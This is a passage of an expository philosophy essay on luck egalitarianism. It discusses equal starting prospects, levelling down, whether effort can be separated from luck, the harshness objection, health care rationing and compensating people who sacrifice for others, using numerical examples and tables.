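These differences may matter less in practice. Arneson expects governments to be "staggeringly ignorant" of people's opportunities for welfare and would often let them use resources as a rough guide. But he would abandon a measure of resources if it was a poor guide to welfare and a better guide was available, which someone who cares about resources for their own sake would have no reason to do.

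### Is one equal start enough?

In 1989 Arneson wrote that once people have equal opportunity for welfare, any later inequality is due to factors within their control. In his postscript he withdrew this claim, calling it "obviously false". Two people may start with the same prospects and make equally sensible choices, but end up unequal because lightning strikes one of them. He therefore described a stricter ideal, which also requires that people end up equally well off if they behave as prudently as we could reasonably expect.

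Vallentyne requires only that people have equal opportunities at the start, whereas luck egalitarians want to correct brute luck throughout life. If two people start with the same risk of malaria and one catches it, he would compensate that person only if a policy of doing so improves everyone's initial prospects.

In Vallentyne's example, the risk of malaria is 10% and a life is worth 100 without the disease and nothing with it, so each person can expect 90. If running a compensation scheme used up so much that everyone would end up with 10, he thinks justice forbids it. But if the scheme reduced the average by only 2, everyone could have 88 for certain. Reasonably cautious people would prefer that to a gamble worth 90 on average, and Vallentyne would then require compensation.

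The example is a good reason not to run the expensive scheme. It doesn't show that the bad luck of the person with malaria is fair, and Vallentyne doesn't quite say that it is. He uses "justice" to mean what we owe people, which includes giving them as much as we can, and he distinguishes this from fairness between people.

Vallentyne also requires the early risks to be actually equal, not just equal as far as anyone knows. If doctors later find that one of the two was born with a gene that made her more likely to fall ill, their prospects were never equal, and she has a claim to compensation. If her illness was certain from the start, she has a claim to full compensation. The two approaches therefore disagree only about events that were still a matter of chance at the starting point.

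### The caste lottery

The philosopher Brian Barry tested the idea of equal initial prospects by imagining a society divided into castes with vastly different chances in life. Suppose we discover that a fair lottery assigns babies to their castes. Every baby then starts with the same prospects, but the society hardly seems just.

Vallentyne admits that common sense supports Barry. He assumes that every caste has the same basic rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, and replies that caste societies waste talent and cause resentment, so abolishing the castes would usually improve everyone's prospects. Cautious people might also prefer a guaranteed 40 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 50 on average.

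He concedes that this reply has limited force. If a society without castes could offer everyone only 20, many people would prefer the lottery, and Vallentyne might have to call the caste society just. He adds that gambling could also produce castes, and anyone who accepts the results of option luck would have to allow them. But babies born into a caste society, unlike gamblers, have not agreed to take the risk.

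Arneson discusses a case in which nurses in a class-divided society secretly swap newborn babies at random. He thinks the swaps would make the society more just, though still far from just. This seems right, because an equal chance of growing up in a rich home is worth something, but a child who grows up in a poor home is still worse off through no choice of her own.

Moving the starting point doesn't help much. If we compare people's prospects when they reach adulthood, as Arneson does, a lottery at birth no longer counts as an equal start, but a lottery on everyone's eighteenth birthday would. Vallentyne also objects that some people with severe mental impairments never become rational agents, so a standard that starts at adulthood would leave them out.

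### What parents do for their children

Even an equal start would last only one generation. Suppose Dev and Carla start with the same amount of money, and each has a daughter. Carla saves her money and Dev chooses to spend his, so a luck egalitarian doesn't object to Carla ending up with more. But when Carla uses her savings to pay for her daughter's education, Dev's daughter falls behind. The inequality between the daughters is brute luck, because it results from their parents' choices and not their own.

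The government could tax Carla's gifts, but parents give more than money. They talk to their children, help them with homework and introduce them to people who may later offer them a job. Most people think parents may do at least some of this for their own children without doing it for everyone else's, and a state that tried to stop them would damage something valuable.

Cohen thinks this may be a reason to accept some inequality between the daughters, but not a reason to call that inequality fair or to equalise something other than advantage.

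A government can also leave Carla alone and do more for Dev's daughter, for instance by paying for tutoring or giving her a grant when she turns eighteen. This works well if Carla only wants her daughter to have a good education. It works less well for prizes that few can win, such as places at a selective university, because improving one daughter's chances reduces the other's. If Carla wants her daughter to stay ahead, any successful help for Dev's daughter will frustrate Carla. But parents have a much weaker claim to keep their children ahead of others than to look after them.

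### Levelling down

Egalitarians in the strict sense, as *Some Questions for Egalitarians* defines them, hold that an unequal distribution is in itself unjust or morally bad. Critics use the levelling-down objection to argue that there is something wrong with valuing equality in itself. Suppose one person has malaria and another is healthy. If someone infected the healthy person, the sick one would no longer be worse off, so strict egalitarians seem to have to say that this would be an improvement in at least one way, although it would help nobody. Bull, in *Levelling Out*, applies the objection to luck egalitarians, who may appear to want to make everyone "equally unlucky".

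One way out is to give up on equality and adopt the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Arneson was already attracted to a version of this view in 1995. It gives us a reason to treat the sick person and no reason to infect the healthy one. But it drops the luck egalitarians' original complaint, that one person is worse off than *another* through no fault or choice of her own.

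Hrishikesh Joshi (2026) gives a recent version of the objection in *Socialism and the Harrison Bergeron Problem*. In Kurt Vonnegut's story "Harrison Bergeron", a future government makes everyone equal by handicapping the gifted, and clever people have to wear a radio that interrupts their thoughts with loud noises. Joshi argues that Cohen's later principle of "socialist equality of opportunity" seems to lead to a society like this, because it would correct for all unchosen disadvantages, including a lack of natural talent. Cohen concentrates on income and would allow incomes to differ only because of people's preferences, such as how much leisure they want.

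Joshi asks why Cohen stops at income, since people also care about status, relationships and the kind of work they do. Cohen joked that he would rather have his socialism "in the warmth of All Souls College", the Oxford college where he worked. Joshi wonders what Cohen could say to a latrine cleaner who would also rather be there. If Cohen has the job because he is better at philosophy, he benefits from talents and a background he did not choose.

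Joshi is right that it would be arbitrary to consider only income. Cohen's own idea of advantage is much broader, and he criticised Dworkin for ignoring unequal chances of satisfying leisure. But Joshi also describes a remedy that harms nobody's abilities, which is to pay the latrine cleaner considerably more than the professor. Cohen could accept this because it isn't levelling down. The professor would lose some income, but the cleaner would gain.

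Money can't make up for everything, though. Some people will never have the talent, looks or friendships they long for, and no amount of money would make them stop minding. In these cases, the only way to make people fully equal may be to take something away from those who are better off.

Cohen and Arneson can refuse to do this because they are pluralists, who think equality is one value among several. A pluralist can say that the handicap radios would remove one kind of unfairness but would still be a terrible idea, because they would harm people's freedom and welfare. According to *Cohen on Socialism, Equality and Community*, Cohen's later work also paired equality of opportunity with a principle of community.

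Pluralists also need this reply when the aim is to help the worst off. Arneson notes that no amount of help could fully compensate some people for their bad genetic luck. A society that put equality first would spend nearly everything on them, until everyone else was almost as badly off. He concludes that equality "should sometimes lose the competition" with other values.

Critics may still deny that levelling down is good in any respect, since it makes nobody better off. A pluralist can answer that unfairness is a relation between people, so removing it can be good in one respect even if nobody benefits. This answer is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody.

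The reply also leaves much undecided. Cohen does not specify the limits that other values set, and Arneson says he was not trying to measure how important equality is. Both can reject the handicap radios, but their principles alone don't determine how heavily a government should tax Carla's gifts to her daughter.

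## Can effort be separated from luck?

If Dev was born with much weaker willpower than Carla, Arneson would not hold him fully responsible for his low savings. But Carla did not choose her willpower either, and people do not choose much of what makes them patient, careful or hard-working. If luck partly explains why some people try harder than others, luck egalitarians need a reason to treat effort differently from talent.

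### The regress argument

The regress argument implies that they have no such reason. It relies on the principle that if the causes of something are a matter of luck for a person, the thing itself is too. Suppose Dev overspent because he is impatient. On this principle, he is responsible for overspending only if he is responsible for his impatience. If he became impatient by giving in to small temptations when he was young, he must also have been responsible for giving in, and for whatever caused that. Eventually the chain reaches causes from before he was born. His overspending is therefore bad luck, and by the same reasoning Carla's saving is good luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the argument to a reckless driver, whose recklessness then counts as his own bad luck.

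The philosopher Galen Strawson gives a version about character. *The Metaphysical Case against Luck Egalitarianism* (van der Deijl, 2013) illustrates it with two students from similar, peaceful backgrounds. Someone offers them both cocaine at their first college party. One accepts, becomes addicted and gets expelled, while the other declines and graduates. The second student may have been more prudent. If she was born prudent or brought up to be, she can't take credit for it. If she chose to become prudent, that choice depended on traits she already had.

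The argument works even if some events happen at random. A random event in the first student's brain might have led him to decline the cocaine, but he would not have controlled that event either.

Many philosophers, including Hurley and Robert Nozick, think this conclusion is so implausible that the principle must be false. Thomas Nagel disagrees. He thinks the principle is more than a generalisation from a few clear cases, because when we apply it to new cases we find that people really did lack control. Opponents of the principle also have to explain why some backgrounds seem to excuse people. If a man commits crimes because of a deprived childhood, we may think he is not fully to blame. But nobody controls their own childhood, so something other than lack of control must explain why his excuses him and other people's do not.

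### If nobody is responsible

Hard determinists hold that earlier causes determine everything people do, and that this rules out responsibility. If they are right, every disadvantage is bad luck, and luck egalitarians seem committed to equal outcomes. Cohen saw that making justice depend on choice might leave political philosophers "up to our necks in the free will problem", but he called that "just tough luck" and did not think it was a reason to abandon the argument.

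Knight (2006) argues in *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* that hard determinism would not refute the view. Luck egalitarians want to compensate people for disadvantages they are not responsible for. If people turn out to be responsible for none of their disadvantages, luck egalitarians can support equal outcomes for that reason. Knight thinks people who favour equal outcomes regardless of choice are in a weaker position, because they need another argument if people turn out to be responsible.

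A government can't wait for philosophers to settle the question, so Knight proposes that it weigh the theories by how likely they are to be true. In his example, A and B have 15 units each and C has 69. A is worse off than C because A made choices that C declined to make, but B made the same choices as C. If nobody is responsible for anything, each should have 33. If people are responsible for their choices, A should keep his 15, while B and C should have 42 each. The table shows these results and two compromises between them.

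| Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 15 | 15 | 69 |
| Nobody is responsible | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| People are responsible for their choices | 15 | 42 | 42 |
| Responsibility is twice as likely as no responsibility | 21 | 39 | 39 |
| No responsibility is twice as likely as responsibility | 27 | 36 | 36 |

Knight would ask a committee of experts on free will to estimate the probabilities. He does not trust the public to do it, because most people know little about the subject and may be guided by stereotypes or self-interest.

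Under either compromise, A gets too little if nobody is responsible and too much if people are. But a government that relied on only one theory could make a bigger mistake, such as leaving A with 15 when he should have 33. The harder problem is that the committee can only estimate whether people are responsible in general. Someone else would have to find out whether A had the same options as C, which is difficult even if everyone agrees about free will.

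### If people can be responsible anyway

Compatibilists think people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes determine them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for what she does if her way of deciding is sensitive enough to reasons, as ordinary deliberation usually is. Suppose Dev would have saved if his employer had offered to double whatever he put aside. This suggests he could respond to reasons and simply preferred to travel. A compulsive gambler who would keep betting whatever anyone offered him to stop seems less able to respond to reasons.

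Fischer and Ravizza also require that the person has at some point taken responsibility for how she makes decisions. Roughly, she must have come to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for praise and blame. Her history therefore matters, though she need not have controlled all of it.

Hurley also rejects the regress principle. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge*, she argues that if responsibility required control over every cause, it would be impossible, since the causes always go back beyond a person's lifetime. She thinks responsibility is possible and depends on how well a person responds to reasons. To explain why some backgrounds excuse people, she looks at how they acquired their ways of deciding. For them to be responsible, that process must have left them sufficiently responsive to the reasons that really apply to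 them. Someone who grew up among people who broke every promise might deliberate carefully as an adult but fail to see good reasons to trust anyone. On Hurley's account, this could make him less responsible than people with happier childhoods, even though they had no more control over their upbringing than he did.

These accounts offer a way to reject the regress principle and still excuse some people because of their past. But people respond to reasons to different degrees, and much of this variation is unchosen. Scheffler makes a similar point about choosing wisely, which he describes as one human skill among others. If Carla simply has more of this skill than Dev, it is unclear why she should benefit from it but not from other inborn talents.

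Knight replies that luck egalitarians can treat poor judgement as a disadvantage like any other and compensate people who are not responsible for it. This reply is consistent, but it leads back to the regress. If Dev neglected to improve his judgement, it was already poor when he did so. Knight grants that luck egalitarians might then have to excuse every bad choice.

Van der Deijl objects that compatibilism supports the wrong kind of responsibility. He uses Scanlon's distinction between attributive responsibility, which makes it appropriate to praise or blame someone, and substantive responsibility, which concerns what people owe one another. We might call the student who took cocaine reckless without thinking he should have a much worse life than the student who declined. Van der Deijl concludes that luck egalitarians who do not think free will is an exception to ordinary causes should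 favour equal outcomes.

Knight answers that we usually act on our blame, and that a society can't let people take advantage of its willingness to pay for whatever they do. But the second reason would apply even if nobody were responsible for anything, since people might still spend more if they expected others to cover the cost. So compensating everyone could be unwise even if the inequality left by refusing to do so is unfair.

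Arneson suggests a more modest kind of responsibility, based on what people can do now. He considers someone with no singing talent who has built his life around becoming an opera singer. Arneson is certain that people's preferences never result entirely from factors within their control. But the singer may be able to change his ambitions with some sacrifice. If doing so would make him as well off as others, they need not compensate him for his disappointment. If it would close only part of the gap, they may have to make up the rest. This standard is much easier to apply than one that requires tracing every cause, although the singer's ability to change may itself be a matter of luck.

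Even a luck egalitarian who accepts compatibilism may find that choice justifies little of the existing inequality. Ana and Carla might both deliberate well and be fully responsible for their decisions. But if Ana chooses between two badly paid jobs and Carla chooses between medicine and law, their choices don't explain most of the difference in their pay.

### Four people and their efforts

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the problem remains even if people are responsible for their effort. It makes the simplest assumption, that talent is entirely a matter of luck and effort is not a matter of luck at all. Claude and Dorothy earn the same, but Claude works hard and has little talent, while Dorothy makes little effort and has plenty of talent.

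| Person | Earnings | Talent | Effort | Reward for effort alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10 | Low | Low | 17.5 |
| Beatrice | 30 | High | High | 22.5 |
| Claude | 20 | Low | High | 22.5 |
| Dorothy | 20 | High | Low | 17.5 |

The last column divides the same total of 80 so that people who make equal effort receive equal amounts and those who make more effort receive more. Other figures would also do this. Payments of 15 and 25, for example, would preserve the extra 10 that hard work originally brought at either level of talent. Neutralising luck therefore determines who should receive equal amounts, but not how much more the hard workers should get.

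Now suppose that Adam's and Beatrice's effort depends on their talent. Adam would have worked hard if he had been talented, and Beatrice would have made little effort if she had not been. Claude would work hard and Dorothy would not, whatever their talents. We could continue to reward actual effort, or reward the average of the effort each person makes and the effort they would have made with the other level of talent. The entry ranks the four under the second method, and the last column below gives one set of payments that fits this ranking and still adds up to 80.

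| Person | Actual effort | Effort with the other level of talent | Reward for actual effort | Reward for average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Low | High | 17.5 | 20 |
| Beatrice | High | Low | 22.5 | 20 |
| Claude | High | High | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Dorothy | Low | Low | 17.5 | 17.5 |

If we reward actual effort, Adam can complain that he would have done exactly what Beatrice did if he had been born with her talent. She gets more than he does for working harder, but she did so only because she was lucky enough to have that talent.

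If we reward average effort, Beatrice can complain that she worked as hard as Claude but gets less because of what she would have done in circumstances she never faced. Dorothy can make the same complaint about Adam, who worked no harder than she did. Most accounts of responsibility are about what people actually do, so it is hard to see how Adam's hypothetical effort could earn him anything. We also have no reliable way to find out what he would have done, and Hurley doubts that such questions always have a definite answer.

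A luck egalitarian could justify looking at these other possible lives by accepting the regress principle, under which Beatrice's effort counts only if she is also responsible for its causes. But the principle would also make Claude's steady effort a matter of luck, so everyone would get 20.

The strength of Adam's complaint depends on why talent affects his effort. He may have made little effort because few people wanted what he could do, so hard work seemed pointless. If so, he had worse options than Beatrice, and we can improve them without guessing how else his life might have gone. If he knew beforehand that hard work would bring him 22.5 whatever his talent, he might well choose to work hard. But if having little talent made him less determined, better pay may not change his behaviour, and we still have to choose between his complaint and Beatrice's.

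Economists' practical answer is to rank each person's effort among people in the same circumstances. This corrects for differences between groups, but it would not help Adam, because Claude has just as little talent and works harder.

### Does removing luck lead to equality?

Even if we knew exactly what was due to luck, Hurley thinks this would give us no reason to make people equal. Once the outsider's shipload of fertiliser had made the two castaways equal, their equality was as much a matter of luck as their earlier inequality. Hurley concludes that the aim of neutralising luck can't justify equality or even define what egalitarians want.

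Hurley and Arneson debated this in a 2001 symposium. Hurley argued that luck egalitarians face a dilemma about what bad luck is. One option is to say that the castaway on the barren island has bad luck because she has less than the other castaway through no doing of her own. Removing this kind of bad luck makes the two equal, but only because the definition already compares them.

They could instead say that she has bad luck because she has less than she might have had. But the castaway on the fertile island might also have landed somewhere better. If we gave each of them the best position they could have had, we would have no reason to expect them to be equal.

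Arneson agrees that we can't infer "we should make people equal" from "this inequality is due to luck". But he thinks we can still ask whether an inequality is worse when it results from luck that people did not choose. Since luck egalitarians take equality as the default, "neutralising luck" can mean removing its unequal effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to affirmative action, which can offset the effects of sexism on university admissions without removing sexism.

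Cohen also accepts that removing luck is not an independent argument for egalitarianism. He compares it to defending utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, by saying that it promotes welfare. This would hardly persuade someone who doubts the theory, because promoting welfare is what the theory recommends.

These replies do not defend equality itself, which limits what the regress argument can show. Nozick could agree that what people own is largely a matter of luck and still insist that they are entitled to it. If nobody is responsible for anything, we should make people equal only if we already thought equality was the right default.

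### When equality is unfair

Cohen goes further than Arneson and says that equality can itself be unfair when it is "in disaccord with choice". In *Unjust Equalities*, Albertsen and Midtgaard (2014) develop this idea with an example from Segall. Prudent and Lazy are stranded on an island. Prudent catches a fish and has a welfare of 20, while Lazy lies on the beach and has 10. Then a big fish washes up next to Lazy and raises his welfare to 20 too.

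Segall sees nothing unjust in the new equality. Albertsen and Midtgaard think Lazy and Prudent should share the benefit of the second fish, which would leave Lazy with 15 and Prudent with 25. If the fish had washed up next to Prudent instead, she would have had 30 and Lazy 10, and Segall would agree that they should share it. Albertsen and Midtgaard think luck should not affect the result in either case.

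Their main argument is that equality can force people to pay for other people's choices. They borrow an example from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, in which two people with the same resources and options choose different lives. One works long hours as a gardener, while the other earns less and plays tennis. If the state equalises their incomes, the gardener, who gave up leisure to earn more, also has to pay for the tennis player's leisure.

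This is a good objection to taxing the gardener, but it applies less well to the fish, since Prudent loses nothing through Lazy's good luck. She can still say that the fish was a windfall and that he has no better claim to it than she does. But she would be asking for a share that makes her better off than he is, and it is less obvious that an *egalitarian* should support her.

In *What (if anything) is egalitarian about luck egalitarianism?*, Franzen argues that views like Albertsen and Midtgaard's are not really egalitarian. Under a test he takes from Hurley, an egalitarian must favour a more equal distribution of *something*, other things being equal. Suppose two distributions match people's choices perfectly, but one is more equal. If all that matters is whether a distribution matches choices, there is no reason to prefer the more equal one. Franzen would call this view "responsibilitarianism".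 Larry Temkin, long regarded as a leading luck egalitarian, has conceded that "Comparative Fairness" would have been a more accurate title for his book *Inequality*.

Franzen thinks the levelling-down objection is weaker against such views. Suppose Meticulous Mary is better off than Sloppy Sam because she makes decisions more carefully. There would be no reason to make her worse off just to bring her down to his level. But if Mary had been just as sloppy as Sam and was better off only by luck, taking away her advantage would count as making things fairer, even if it helped nobody. The objection therefore still applies to differences due to luck.

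Cohen can also pass Hurley's test, because he favours equality of access to advantage. In another of Franzen's examples, Sam becomes as well off as Mary by inheriting his father's fortune. If Mary could expect no such inheritance, Sam had access to an advantage that she lacked. Cohen can object to their equal wealth on egalitarian grounds because it results from this unequal access.

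## Is every disadvantage that someone chose fair?

Even when a disadvantage clearly results from someone's own free choice, it can seem wrong to make him bear it alone. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, describes an uninsured driver who recklessly causes an accident and is severely injured. He could have driven carefully or bought insurance, so he has bad option luck, and luck egalitarians seem to have no reason to send an ambulance. Philosophers call this the harshness objection. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has a similar example about a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, knowing the risk, and gets badly hurt in a crash.

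Anderson says that luck egalitarianism "in its pure form" would not require society to bail out people who imprudently fail to insure. Rakowski accepts this, but most luck egalitarians are unwilling to, and some would make insurance compulsory. Anderson objects that this is paternalistic, since it limits people's freedom for their own good. But compulsory insurance can also protect other people. If paramedics will pick up an injured driver whether or not he is insured, others have to pay when he isn't. This argument assumes that we should not leave him by the road, though, and luck egalitarians have trouble explaining why we shouldn't.

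The objection also assumes more than the definition of luck egalitarianism includes. In *When Is Inequality Fair?*, Elford (2018) separates the claim that unchosen inequalities are unfair from the claim that chosen ones are fair. The first claim implies nothing about the driver, so the objection applies only to luck egalitarians who also accept the second. But luck egalitarians need some version of the second claim to explain why Carla doesn't have to top up Dev's savings. They therefore have to say how the driver differs from Dev, or find some other reason to help the driver.

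### Reasons to help the motorcyclist

Fleurbaey would guarantee everyone a minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks justice requires us to help people who end up very badly off, even if the cause is option luck. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan reaches a similar result by applying luck egalitarianism only to what people have beyond their basic needs.

Both concede that choice makes no difference below the minimum, so it matters a great deal where the minimum is set. If it covers only emergency treatment, the motorcyclist will survive but may not be able to afford a wheelchair. If it covers health care, housing and a comfortable pension, Carla will pay for most of Dev's retirement.

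Segall treats need as a separate value. The motorcyclist may have no complaint of unfairness against careful riders, but careful riders still have a duty to help him, which Segall bases on solidarity and people's basic needs. This view fits well with Cohen's and Arneson's pluralism. It implies that luck egalitarianism covers only part of what people owe one another, and it doesn't settle what to do when fairness and need conflict.

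Serena Olsaretti and Zofia Stemplowska look instead at how severe a consequence a choice can justify. The motorcyclist chose to ride without a helmet, but he did not choose how society would hold him responsible for it. We could fine him, send him part of the hospital bill or let him die. Olsaretti calls a rule for deciding which consequences a choice should have a "principle of stakes".

Stemplowska thinks people should never lose certain things, such as equal treatment before the law, however foolish they have been. But on her view, a reckless mountain climber may have no claim to a rescue that would burden other people too much. She avoids the harshest results by conceding that responsibility alone doesn't determine which losses people should bear.

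Elford warns that a reason can justify an inequality without making it fair. Suppose a government charges injured riders half the cost of their treatment because this persuades other people to wear helmets. The charge may be good policy, but that doesn't explain why it is fair for an injured rider to be poorer than one who took the same risk and got home safely.

Knight's view that all luck is unfair deals with this better. Suppose 100 people ride without helmets, and two of them have injuries that cost 100 each to treat. If each of the 100 pays 2, the expected cost of the risk, they cover both injuries, and careful riders pay nothing. The view is still harsh on someone like Fiona, who set fire to her own house and was almost certain to lose it.

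Followers of Dworkin can say that helping the motorcyclist is charity. On this view, it would be unfair for him to make other people pay because he prefers to ride without a helmet or insurance, but they may still have a duty to be kind to him. This preserves the link between choice and fairness, but it means that he can't complain of *injustice* if nobody helps him. It also makes it harder to justify taxing people who don't want to contribute.

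Vallentyne could allow the tax if the state had announced the scheme in advance, but he would not usually require the state to set one up. I find the charity reply least convincing, because a paramedic who drove past the motorcyclist would wrong him, not just be ungenerous.

### Smokers, drinkers and scarce treatment

Hospitals can't always help everyone, so treating a reckless patient may mean turning away a careful one. Rahim notes in *Applying Luck Egalitarianism to Health Resource Allocation* that American health care mostly ignores why people fall ill, though patients with alcohol use disorder may be ineligible for a liver transplant.

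Even this exception may have little to do with responsibility, since past drinking can affect how well the treatment works. A surgeon who expects a patient to damage his new liver is predicting what the patient will do. A man who gave up drinking ten years ago might be an excellent candidate for surgery and still be responsible for the failure of his first liver.

Luck egalitarians such as Segall, Albertsen and Knight think responsibility can matter in deciding who gets medical treatment, alongside need and other values. Suppose two patients need the same liver equally urgently and would benefit equally from it. One ignored years of warnings about his drinking, while the other inherited a liver disease. If the drinker gets the liver, the other patient dies because she had to compete with someone who could have stayed well. Some luck egalitarians add that considering responsibility respects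 people's ability to run their own lives.

This argument is strongest when one patient has wrongfully endangered the other. Eskens (2023), in *Reciprocity, Inequality, and Unsuccessful Rescues*, presumes that people in danger should have equal chances of rescue, but says that this can change when one of them has wrongfully forced the rescuer to choose between them. Suppose Anderson's driver also hit a pedestrian, and the hospital has only one operating room. Few people would want the surgeon to decide whom to operate on by tossing a coin.

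Unlike the driver, smokers have usually not put the other patients in hospital, and many of them started smoking young, in places where most adults smoked. Rahim makes a similar point about diet, which may reflect poverty and a lack of shops selling fresh food more than a decision to eat badly. If hospitals gave such patients lower priority, they would often take treatment away from people who were already worse off through no choice of their own.

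Luck egalitarians have a good reply to this in principle. Albertsen and Knight argued in 2015 that luck egalitarians should consider people's health together with their other advantages. A poor smoker may then have a stronger claim to treatment than a rich non-smoker, because her unchosen disadvantages outweigh the one she chose. But the hospital would have to investigate her childhood and finances before treating her, and it lacks the time and information to do so.

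Doctors may also find it hard to tell whether smoking caused a particular patient's illness. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 smokers develop a disease, and 10 of them would have developed it anyway. Smoking caused the other 20 cases, but the doctors may have no way of knowing which ones. If they move all 30 patients down the waiting list, they penalise 10 people for an illness that smoking did not cause. The remaining 970 smokers took the same risk and are not penalised.

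A tobacco tax avoids some of these problems, because everyone who takes the risk pays for it and doctors can treat patients without asking about their past. It is still hard on people who became addicted as teenagers, and it takes a larger share of income from poor smokers than from rich ones. But paying the tax is much less serious than losing a place in the queue for surgery.

Rahim argues that lower priority can also be discrimination, for example when a hospital treats two people with the same disability differently because it blames one of them for having it. Deciding who is to blame may itself be demeaning. Albertsen has replied that such a policy can harm patients without showing them disrespect. That seems possible if doctors apply a clear rule to a recent and obvious choice, but less so if they have to judge how a patient has lived for forty years.

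Rahim would count responsibility only where people had a real choice and there was little danger of making existing disadvantages worse. In her example, tourists who get hurt doing something dangerous on holiday might get lower priority than local patients or pay more. Charging them more seems better than making them wait, since most could have bought travel insurance.

### When people choose to help someone else

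In 2014 the American doctor Ian Crozier travelled to Sierra Leone to help fight an Ebola epidemic. He knew he might catch the disease, and he did. He was flown home and spent 40 days in hospital. Crozier chose his risk at least as freely as a tourist who goes rock climbing, but hardly anyone would say that his choice weakened his claim to treatment.

Anderson raised the same problem about people who give up paid work to care for a child or a sick relative. They know they will earn less, so luck egalitarians seem committed to calling their lower income fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the case of someone who has a duty to save a person from a burning house and gets burned doing it. On Dworkin's definition, the rescuer's injuries are bad option luck.

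The entry's other example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 5. A woman cooperates because she doesn't want to exploit her partner, although she knows that he may exploit her. He does, and she gets 0. She took a calculated risk, but it would be strange to tell her that the result is fair.

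Luck egalitarians could reward people who end up worse off by doing good, but the reward need not match the loss. Eyal (2007), in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*, describes a man who puts out a fire at his neighbour's house because he hears a baby crying inside, while his own empty house burns down. If the risk to his house seemed small when he decided, his action may deserve only a modest reward, even though he lost his home.

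Arneson has considered treating a moral duty as a kind of force, so that someone who does her duty has not freely chosen the resulting disadvantage. This would support a claim to compensation for the rescuer in the burning house, but not for someone who does more than her duty. Eyal finds that hard to accept, because a person who takes an extraordinary risk to save a baby seems to have at least as strong a claim as someone who does only what morality requires.

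Eyal's own solution is that a choice makes a disadvantage fair only if the choice was at least somewhat wrong. The man who saved the baby did nothing wrong, and neither does a woman who stays in a county where an earthquake occurs once in a thousand years instead of moving to a safer one, so their choices don't make any resulting disadvantage fair.

But Dev did nothing wrong either. It was permissible for him to spend his wages on travel and restaurants, so on Eyal's principle it seems unfair that he has less than Carla. Eyal counts it as wrong to develop expensive tastes and then ask society to pay for them, but Dev may never have asked anyone for anything. Eyal also points out that gamblers and people who give to charity agree to part with their money and so waive any claim to get it back. Dev likewise has no claim to get his money back from the restaurants, but that doesn't show that he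 has waived a claim to be as well off as Carla. A principle that makes his position unfair gives up much of the role that choice was supposed to play in the theory.

### Creating a loss or taking it on

Thaysen and Albertsen (2016), in *When bad things happen to good people*, propose a narrower change, which is to hold people responsible only for the disadvantages they create. They distinguish creating a disadvantage from deciding who suffers it. In their main example, a brick is about to hit someone in a crowded street. A passer-by pushes him out of the way and is hit instead. Someone was going to get hurt whatever she did, so she only moved the injury from him to herself and did not create it.

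Compensating her costs other people no more than compensating the man would have. Thaysen and Albertsen think that if he had foolishly walked under the brick after seeing it fall, he should pay her. He would then have created the disadvantage, and making him pay keeps society from subsidising his foolishness.

They also limit how much a rescuer can claim. If she could have foreseen that she would lose more than the rescue saved, she is responsible for the excess. The same applies if she ignored a method with a smaller loss to her, or pushed aside someone who was ready to do the rescue and would have lost less.

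Suppose a woman gives up a salary of 30,000 to look after her father, who would otherwise suffer at least as great a loss. If her brother was willing to do it and would have given up only 20,000, she can claim 20,000. If he was able to help but refused, she can claim the full 30,000, because Thaysen and Albertsen compare her only with people who were willing to help.

The table compares this proposal with the other two. It assumes that all the costs were foreseeable.

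| Case | Duty counts as force | Only wrongful choices count | Only creating a loss counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required rescue costs less than it saves | Compensate | Compensate | Compensate |
| A rescue goes beyond duty but costs less than it saves | Don't compensate | Compensate | Compensate |
| A rescue goes beyond duty and costs more than it saves | Don't compensate | Compensate in full | Compensate up to the loss prevented |
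| Dev spends his wages on himself | Don't compensate | Apparently compensate | Don't compensate |

The last column gives the most plausible results, but the principle may not help all the carers Anderson had in mind. Thaysen and Albertsen say that a rescuer is generally responsible for the cost if she is responsible for the other person's need. A daughter did not create her father's need for care, but a mother who chose to have a child seems to have created the child's need. On this principle, the mother's lost earnings might therefore count as fair.

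Luck egalitarians could reply that the child has a claim to care whatever its parents chose. That would be a reason to provide nurseries and child benefits, but not necessarily to make up the mother's lost wages. If we want to compensate her as well, we need another reason, such as the benefit everyone gets when people raise children.

The principle also implies that the loser of an ordinary bet has an unfair disadvantage, because a bet only moves money from one person to another. Thaysen and Albertsen accept this implication but would let the result of the bet stand, for much the same reasons as Dworkin.

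### Aodh, Brigid and Conor

David O'Brien developed the problem further in "Can Luck Egalitarians Handle Self-Sacrifice?" (*Ethics*, 2026). Lippert-Rasmussen explains O'Brien's argument in a philosophy blog post, PEA Soup's *Ethics Discussion* (2026). In the example O'Brien gives, Aodh and Brigid are walking past a river when they see that Conor is about to suffer serious harm in it. Rescuing him would leave Aodh almost no worse off and Brigid modestly worse off. Aodh has a duty to help but refuses. This leaves Brigid with a duty to help, so she rescues Conor and ends up worse off than Aodh.

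Suppose Aodh, Brigid and Conor each have 100. Conor will lose 80 unless one of the others rescues him. Aodh would lose 1 by doing so, and Brigid would lose 20. Aodh walks on and Brigid helps, so she ends up with 80 while the other two still have 100. Her loss results from her own choice, since she could have walked on too. Yet it seems clearly unfair that she has less than Aodh.

The case is harder for luck egalitarians than a simple rescue because Aodh and Brigid faced the same emergency. Temkin argues that a rescuer can be unfairly worse off because she did not choose to be in a situation where someone needed her help. Thaysen and Albertsen point out that this explains why she is unfairly worse off than people who would have helped but were somewhere else, but not why she is unfairly worse off than someone who was there and refused.

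Lippert-Rasmussen considers the reply that luck egalitarianism, as O'Brien states it, gives only a *sufficient* condition for unfairness, so an inequality that someone chose can still be unfair for other reasons. Here the inequality might be unfair because Aodh left Brigid with a duty that she would not have had if he had done his own. But Lippert-Rasmussen notes that luck egalitarians generally take their theory to be complete.

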